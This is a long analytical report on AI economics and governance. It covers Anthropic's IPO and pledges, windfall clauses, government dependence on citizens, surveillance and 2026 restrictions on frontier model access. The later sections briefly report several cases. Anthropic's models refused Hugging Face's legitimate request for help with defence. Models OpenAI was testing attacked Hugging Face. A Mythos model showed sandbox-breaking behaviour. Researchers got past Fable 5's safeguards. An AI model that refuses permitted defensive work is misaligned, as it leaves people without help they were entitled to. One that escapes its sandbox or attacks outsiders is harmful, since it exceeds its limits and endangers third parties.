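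The disclosures seem to have put off few buyers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could cause some investors to discount the shares. The company had expected to sell them for $70 to $78 but priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50. Nobody knows what shares in an ordinary company with the same products would have fetched. The price later fell briefly below $83, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

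Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The offer price valued the company at $1.1 trillion on existing shares and $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it may have to issue, so the pledge was worth roughly $55 billion to $75 billion. The founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. Each held about 240 million ordinary shares and options, worth around $20 billion before the cost of exercising the options. These gifts transfer a very large amount of income but hardly any control, because the fund's shares carry no votes and the founders keep their 50.1% however much they give away.

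Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor quoted by Ortutay, says the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. After the listing, Amodei promised not to bend to "business or political pressure" and said the money strengthened the company's resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The cash makes Anthropic less dependent on its next investor, but the $895 billion of commitments reduce that independence, since a long pause in sales would leave the company owing huge sums for computers it wasn't using.

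Investors in OpenAI have no comparable public document, because its June filing was confidential. OpenAI said at the time that a listing might be a while off because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has since postponed its listing and cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors showed less interest than expected. OpenAI has also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. In that position, it will find it harder to turn down an investor who objects to giving things away.

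### A promise made before anyone is rich

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract early, while the promise is still easy to make, to donate part of any extreme profits. Profits would count as extreme based on their size relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The donation rate would rise in brackets, like an income tax. The table applies their illustrative brackets to a firm whose annual profit is 2% of gross world product, assuming gross world product is $110 trillion.

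| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Firm's profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $110 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $990 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,100 billion | $220 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The firm would owe $229.9 billion a year, which is about 10.5% of its $2.2 trillion profit and a little under $30 for each person in the world. If four firms split that profit equally, each would owe only $4.4 billion, for a total of $17.6 billion. The brackets are therefore aimed at a single dominant company and would collect little from a group of very rich ones.

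The obvious difficulty is enforcement. A firm could move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or reinvest so heavily that it reported no profit. A carefully written contract can address these accounting tricks by covering the whole corporate group, requiring outside audits, and naming beneficiaries who are entitled to sue. A firm that earned 2% of world output might also be powerful enough to ignore a court. That would be harder while it still needed courts to protect its property and make its customers pay, but easier if it no longer depended on the state.

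A developer seems more likely to renegotiate a windfall clause than to openly defy it. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading developer, and OpenAI replaced it before profits came near the cap. The parties agreed to new terms, so no court had to rule on a breach. A windfall clause would last longer if independent beneficiaries had to approve any change.

Another objection is that a developer that signs will lose investors to rivals that don't. O'Keefe and colleagues think the cost of signing is small because windfall profits are unlikely and far off, and that signing may bring goodwill from staff, the public and governments. A firm that earns less than $110 billion a year would pay nothing, so the clause takes no money from a company struggling to keep up. Investors who see a serious chance of a windfall would care more, but developers could agree that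 the clause takes effect only when their main rivals sign too.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied this choice with a model of firms racing to build very powerful AI. If everyone shares the prize, each firm has less to gain by cutting corners on safety to win it. In their model, firms benefit from joining the clause under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous. That supports the proposal in principle, though the model does not show whether real investors would accept it.

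### Why holders cling to their share

The case for signing early assumes that investors care mainly about how much money they will have. They may also care about having more than others. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI will one day replace all human labour, and the wages that people used to earn will go to whoever controls the AI. How much of this AI labour each household gets depends on its wealth at the moment the technology arrives:

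household's share = (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ ÷ the average of that quantity over all households

The parameter λ determines how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth, where a share of 1 is the average amount. For example, half of all households might have 1.5 times the average wealth and the other half 0.5 times. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, the richer half get 1.5 times the average and the poorer half get 0.5 times. If λ is 2, the richer half get 1.8 times the average and the poorer half get 0.2 times. Maresca thinks λ may well be above 1, since control of AI could go disproportionately to the very wealthiest.

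Capital in this model earns an ordinary return and also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. Suppose the ordinary return is 3% and households value the extra claim at another 7% a year. Nobody would lend at 3% when buying capital is worth 10%, so interest rates rise to about 10%. With λ at 1, Maresca estimates a one-year interest rate of 9.85% or 16.34%, depending on which of two sets of forecasts households believe about when the technology will arrive. With λ at 0, the rate is just over 3% in both cases. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds much less, bringing the rates to 10.87% and 18.51%.

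Households all start with the same wealth and all save more, so each ends up with the same share of AI labour as before but has consumed less in the meantime.

The exact rates deserve little confidence. Households in the model initially save around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme, and they all share the beliefs of forecasters who follow AI closely. The model assumes that wealth determines who gets AI labour, but doesn't explain how. It also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so one household's gain is always another's loss, whereas in reality companies can build more data centres. Because all households are equally rich, the model can't show how inequality would develop.

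The incentive is plausible, and it gives shareholders a reason to resist dilution beyond the immediate loss, although Maresca doesn't discuss company shares. Suppose an investor's whole fortune is 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company gives a public fund five new shares for every 100 that exist. Her stake falls from $10 billion to about $9.5 billion, a loss of 4.8%. She also expects to lose about 4.8% of her future AI labour if it will go to people in proportion to their wealth, or about 9.3% if λ is 2. She would also fall behind investors in rival companies that gave nothing away.

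Anthropic's founders can more easily promise to give away 80% of their wealth because they keep a special share that gives them control. An ordinary investor has no such share, so her wealth is her only claim on the future.

If households expected AI labour to be shared equally regardless of what they owned, they would lose the extra reason to save, and the investor would lose part of her reason to refuse. But she can't create that expectation by giving up her own shares. That would take a commitment that also covered her rivals, made by someone with the power to enforce it on all of them.

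## Why a government might prefer AI that makes it less dependent on its citizens

A government can bind every company at once, so it could promise citizens an equal claim on AI labour, which no single investor can do. Whether it would want to make that promise depends partly on how much it needs those citizens. Rulers have shared power partly because they needed taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers, and AI that does their work makes rulers less dependent on them.

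### What a state needs people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds on Charles Tilly's 1990 argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state that wants a productive economy has to educate its workforce, and one that wants a motivated mass army has a reason to extend political rights. Tax collection works mainly because most people pay without being forced. Even dictators need people, at least to staff the police. According to the paper, authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

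Technology has previously changed how much governments depend on their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes an example from research on competition between states. Bronze weapons were very effective but the metal was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed states to arm a large part of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. AI could similarly concentrate power if only a few organisations can afford to run frontier models, or spread it if good models run on home computers.

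### How the budget changes the incentive

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and the government taxes income from labour at 25% and income from capital at 15%. The table shows what happens to tax revenue if automation cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 20% while output and tax rates stay the same.

| | Labour earns 60, capital 40 | Labour earns 20, capital 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 15 | 5 |
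| Tax from capital | 6 | 12 |
| Total revenue | 21 | 17 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 71% | 29% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra revenue if capital income rises by 10% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The last two rows matter most for the government's behaviour. A training scheme that costs 1 a year and raises wages by 10% makes money for the government before automation but loses it afterwards. If spending the same amount on power lines for data centres raised capital income by 10%, the reverse would be true. After automation, a government that cared only about revenue would drop the training and build the power lines. One that also wanted votes would keep the training if the support gained from it was worth at least 0.5.

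Automation can also leave a government short of money. In the example, revenue falls from 21 to 17, so the economy has to grow by about 24% to restore it. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled this problem in the European Union's 27 economies, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, a far smaller change than the one in the table. Output grows by 12% and wages rise, but if public services expand as fast as people's demand for them, the budget deficit grows by nearly 1% of the economy.

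If the government instead holds services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of the economy. The difference between the two policies roughly measures how much a government could save by letting services lag behind what people want. It could do this without cutting services. In the main scenario, services can grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, while meeting demand would require them to grow by 11.3%. Bastani and colleagues don't predict which policy governments will choose.

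A government that collects more tax from capital also comes to depend more on the owners of that capital. If foreigners supply all the new machines, the deficit in the model grows even when services stay fixed, because much of the income escapes tax. So automation may make a government less attentive to workers and more attentive to a few AI companies that could move their data centres abroad.

None of this has yet happened on a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of income in the United States has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Carvalho thinks AI could break this pattern because it automates cognitive work, spreads globally at low cost, has uses in almost every industry and matters to national security. These are reasons to take the possibility of a large fall in labour's share seriously, but they don't establish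 that it will happen.

### The resource curse

Some governments already rely mainly on rents from oil or minerals, which take few workers to produce, instead of taxes on their people's work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly, stay poorer and have worse governments than similar countries without such wealth, a pattern known as the resource curse. Better schools do little to increase oil production, so a ruler who relies on oil has less reason to build them. People who pay little tax may also demand less say over government spending, and the ruler can use the rents to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

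The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over very long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies kept much of the money until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s, and that oil has hindered democracy since then. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the government collects the rent, so a government that cannot tax its AI companies would not become a rentier state.

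Two countries with similar resources can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to only 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler was fighting an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he began to expand public services.

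Writers on AI sometimes overstate the resource curse. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example, where nearly three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite untapped minerals worth $24 trillion. But a government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground, and the country has been through long wars, so its poverty is weak evidence of how rents affect a ruler's incentives.

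### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" extends this argument to AI. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI can do nearly all work, people stop making them money. A government that no longer expects to tax pupils' future wages, for example, has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

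One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the example budget, capital supplies 71% of revenue after automation, close to the Saudi figure. The comparison is imperfect because that capital could belong to millions of savers and thousands of companies, whereas Saudi oil belongs to the state.

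AI could also be a worse curse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives even a lazy ruler some reason to prepare the population for other work, but AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace these people too, and they doubt that the threat of revolt that helped Omanis would still work against a government with cheap drones and good surveillance. They conclude that autocracies with such AI will succumb to the curse and that democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

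The weakest claim in this argument is that governments will lose all incentive to invest in people. In the example, workers still supply 29% of revenue, and the incentive fades gradually as that share falls. Another claim is that a state that taxes AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind rivals that don't. That depends on the size of the tax, since a rich country can spend a lot on its people before its security suffers.

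*Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters have more leverage while the economy still needs them. But the tax would make the government rely more on AI companies and less on workers for revenue, so it would pay for people's needs without restoring their bargaining power.

### Losing influence without a power grab

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers deliberately block changes that might remove them from power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which citizens can lose influence without anyone intending it. A tax office replaces staff with AI to save money. An army automates because its rivals have, and ministers prefer systems that don't take bribes or build up power of their own. Each decision is defensible, and many would improve services, but together they replace the people whose cooperation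 the state used to need.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make governments less dependent on their citizens for security forces as well as for taxes. Soldiers who come from the population may refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, which limits how badly a government can treat its citizens. Suppose a secret order to arrest opposition candidates has to pass through 20 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. If AI does most of the work and only three officers are involved, the chance falls to 14%.

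The legal system is the remaining link between a government and its citizens. If AI drafts laws and helps to interpret them, the law may become too complicated for people to use without AI. Some judges have begun to use AI. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that in 2023 a Colombian judge became the first to say publicly that he had used AI to help with a ruling. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, began asking AI about the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. Judges have long used dictionaries for this purpose, and they still make the decisions, so these cases are evidence that courts are adopting AI but not yet that people are losing influence.

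Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but ministers rely on AI for advice on decisions, and protest has little effect because the state can run without the protesters. In absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance. Drago and Laine mostly expect powerful people to benefit, at least for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even presidents may end up approving decisions they no longer understand.

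They also doubt that one part of society can make up for failures in another. For example, if the government supported people who lost their wages, those people would face the problem Hadshar raised about living on handouts.

A government that sees this happening could try to stop it by, for instance, requiring human officials in important posts. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because every rule that gives up some of AI's benefits creates a reason to evade it, and countries without the rules may pull ahead. The seriousness of the problem therefore depends heavily on how much human officials slow a government down and how much more they cost than AI. A country can keep a person in charge of arrests without losing a war, even if that slows the police by an hour, but it will not keep people in charge of missile defence for long if that means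 losing. The argument is almost entirely conceptual and includes no estimate of how much influence people would lose at a given level of automation.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that AI helps a government control unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news articles. They also matched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition AI companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. They then compared prefectures, the level of local government below a province, from quarter to quarter.

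Unrest seems to lead the police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that agencies were responding to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might cause both unrest and police spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but has no obvious direct connection with police budgets. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted from these raised AI purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method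 splits the data randomly, and the median estimate over 100 repetitions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Beraja and colleagues also tested whether the technology reduces unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore checked whether weather that usually brings unrest brings less of it where the police already own more AI. One standard deviation more AI in a prefecture reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally add 12 incidents added about nine. More cameras alone made no clear difference, but more cameras and more AI together reduced the effect by at least half.

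Two checks make other explanations less likely. Facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect on unrest, so the result is probably not due to well-run cities buying more technology of every kind. Past unrest also did not change the effect of the weather.

The one-quarter figure is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%, and the data in the basic version are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Unrest is also very unevenly spread. Prefectures average 2.4 incidents per quarter, but the standard deviation is 18.5, so a few places with frequent unrest may strongly influence the results. News reports also miss some protests, especially under censorship, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of events.

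A year after buying AI, police departments hired noticeably fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work instead of patrols. This is a small-scale version of the change that Kulveit and colleagues predict for security forces.

Companies gained as well. A company whose first security contract was in a place with above-average unrest had produced about ten more software products than expected within two years of the contract, an increase of nearly 49%. Many were for ordinary commercial customers. Such companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies whose first contract in similar places came from another part of the government. This is a large effect because very few of these companies export. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

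They conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. A government that buys AI to control its people makes its hold on power more secure and strengthens its AI industry, whereas the tsar had to choose between security and railways. They add that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, and that they inferred the political motive for a contract from its timing. The study period ends before today's language models, which can read messages as well as recognise faces.

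### Surveillance outside China

Other governments have since used similar tools, though nobody seems to have measured the effects as carefully. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that Iran was using facial recognition, drones and a phone app to enforce its headscarf rules for women. The app let approved members of the public report women in cars, so the system still relied on thousands of willing informers.

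Democracies can adopt these tools too. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Tens of thousands still marched in Budapest that June. A government still has to punish the people it identifies, and punishing a large crowd is difficult where courts and voters can object. This is only one march, but it is a reason not to assume that a tool that reduces unrest by a quarter in China would do the same elsewhere.

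### Votes, oil money and useful services

Voters keep their legal power even if the economy stops needing them. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is strong evidence that governments can look after a group that isn't economically useful. But retired people also have working children who want them cared for, and nearly everyone expects to grow old. A population in which hardly anyone works would have no such allies, and would depend much more on courts and officials to enforce election results that a government would rather ignore.

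Norway is the usual example of a country that shares its resource wealth, which it does through a large public fund. Drago and Laine accept the example but note that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, long before it found oil. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's established democracies but offers little reassurance to people elsewhere. Norway is also a weak test of the theory because its government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its border, and no democracy has yet had to survive once its people's work was no longer needed.

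Governments also buy a great deal of AI that helps citizens, such as systems that manage traffic or monitor pollution, and the officials who choose these systems usually don't intend to weaken anyone. But a system that helps citizens can also weaken them. An AI tax office that answers questions in a minute helps a shopkeeper with a late return, but it also employs fewer people who might refuse an order to audit the government's critics. Requiring a named official to approve every audit would keep some of the protection those employees provided, without slowing the answers to taxpayers' questions.

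## Why the strongest models are kept from some companies and countries

Governments and developers also decide which foreigners may use an AI system. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government kept several of the strongest models from most companies and countries, some for two weeks and others for most of the year. The main reason they gave was security, but the restrictions would also have helped anyone who wanted to stay ahead of rivals or bargain over access.

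### Three motives for one restriction

A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them and criminals exploit them, so giving it to engineers first can prevent harm. Suppose a bank's software has 600 flaws that a new model could find, and its engineers can fix 50 a week. If everyone gets the model today, criminals can search for all 600. If the bank gets it eight weeks early, only 200 remain at the public launch. A similar bank without early access still has all 600, except any in shared software that other companies have already fixed. That makes it an easier target than the first bank.

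A company or country with the best model may also keep it from rivals to protect its lead. Using the model even for harmless work, such as bookkeeping or chemistry, would make those rivals richer and speed up their research.

The last motive is leverage, which means trading access for concessions. Suppose the best American model is worth $10 billion a year to an allied government, and the best alternative is worth $8 billion. The United States could demand concessions worth up to $2 billion a year before the ally would be better off with the alternative. If the alternative were worth only $5 billion, the United States could demand up to $5 billion a year.

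| Motive | Who should get access | When the restriction should end |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | People who can reduce the danger, wherever they live | When safeguards work, or similar models are available anyway |
| Keeping a lead | The leader and partners who don't compete with it | When rivals catch up |
| Gaining leverage | Whoever offers something in return | When the excluded side gives way, though the threat remains |

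Someone with any of these motives could talk about safety, sincerely or not, so who gets access and who doesn't is better evidence of their motive than the reason they give.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) names nine companies among the partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. They could use it for defence and were expected to share what they learned.

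Anthropic said similar capabilities would soon reach people who might not use them safely, so defenders needed to act first. It reported thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. It did not plan to make the preview generally available, but hoped to release other models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

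Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. The new partners included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the enlarged project would have reached about 0.1% of them.

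A week later Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. This let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities to the public and restrict only the dangerous ones.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after that release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls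 the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but it gave no specific details of the security concern in its letter. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that hardly any new model could be released if the government recalled every model for such a weakness. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

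Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed off. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense as a way to prevent harm, because Anthropic had vetted those users. But the approved organisations were all American, even though the Glasswing project had partners in many other countries.

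The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a stronger filter, which would also block more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick saying that the government's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America’s leadership in AI". This is weak evidence that officials wanted to keep a lead, since politicians say such things about many policies.

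### How excluded countries reacted

The European Union said the order showed its need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that relying on a few American companies was risky, according to Semafor. At the G7 summit that week, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, according to Newsday (2026).

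British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Europe felt exposed because the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology, while the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* notes that allies were used to American limits on chips, but limits on models were newer to them and felt more severe. A country can keep using chips it has already bought, but it can lose access to a model on an American server within hours.

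Even a small risk of losing access can outweigh the benefit of a better model. In the earlier example, an ally gains $2 billion a year by choosing the American model over its $8 billion alternative. If a sudden cut-off would cause $40 billion of disruption, a 5% chance of one each year cancels the gain. One short shutdown could therefore lead an ally that had put the chance at 1% to raise its estimate and change its plans. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school whom Nolan quotes, similarly argues that unilateral control might increase American leverage at first but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

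They can't do so quickly. France's Mistral is Europe's main developer, and its models trail the American ones. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a technology package that would need an estimated €422 billion over a decade, but had not settled how to finance it. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, suggests that Europe build smaller and more efficient models instead of trying to match American ones. That seems sensible for everyday services, but less so for defence against attackers who have the best models.

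Several allies asked to be included in access to US models instead of seeking independence from them. G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access, which would help them build stronger defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an official from the United Arab Emirates asks for trusted partners to help design the controls. The EU's spokesperson said it wanted access to Mythos but that its laws were "not up for negotiation". That suggests the EU expected access to become part of a wider bargain, though Axios doesn't identify any concession Washington demanded in exchange. Axios also reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, so Washington still had some leverage after the order.

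### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

While the order was still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked for such a limit before a launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

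OpenAI agreed but said, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. The preview began on 26 June. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after testing and that OpenAI set the general release for 9 July.

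It is unclear how much choice OpenAI had. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order in June had asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. In July, however, unnamed sources told CNBC that the White House was starting to choose which companies could use new models. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also includes a denial from a White House official, who said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Both accounts could be partly right, because a developer that has just watched its main rival lose two models for 18 days may not feel free to refuse a request.

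OpenAI itself announced limits on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, the first model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon with extra safeguards, but to restrict its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then offer them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

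The testers include the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name them. Forlini also gives an example of how limits can do harm. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

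### What has changed since October

Access to the restricted models has widened. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one model. Organisations can apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes for security and biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service can also use Mythos within that service without joining the security programme. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the model's safeguards are just as robust.

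Indian companies had complained of being excluded from Project Glasswing, which at first had no Indian members. The industry association Nasscom reportedly told Anthropic that Indian companies maintain software used all over the world. The June expansion included India. In November Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, said it had obtained Mythos 5.2, but it did not disclose its level of access, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

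American public bodies have gained too. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that qualified security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud for the American government, and that some organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed, so the figure is weak evidence of how much safer the trial made anyone.

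### Five tests of a restriction

Five questions help distinguish restrictions that prevent harm from those that serve another purpose. No single answer is decisive, because a genuine safety measure may also be profitable or badly designed.

| Test | Mythos models | Order of 12 June | GPT-5.6 | Astra's cyber functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a measured danger? | Yes, with outside evidence | None given in the letter | Concerns, but no measurement in the reports | Yes, by OpenAI |
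| Does the limit end when the danger is handled? | It has eased, with no end date | Yes, but it could return | Yes, after 13 days | OpenAI plans to ease it |
| Are recipients chosen by need? | Largely | No, by nationality | Unclear | Apparently, but their names are secret |
| Does the withholder profit from the capability? | Yes | Possibly, through leverage | Possibly | Yes |
| Does an outsider review the decision? | Outsiders test the model, not the list of users | No known review | No known review | No known review of the list of users |

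The strongest evidence of danger is for Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement over earlier models on multi-step simulated attacks. The evidence is less clear for later models. On Anthropic's own test of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells more widely, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. On this measure, public safety depends more on the safeguards than on the difference between the two models, though the gap might be wider on harder tasks.

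The June order does worst on this test. Anthropic says several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners removed very little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't publish.

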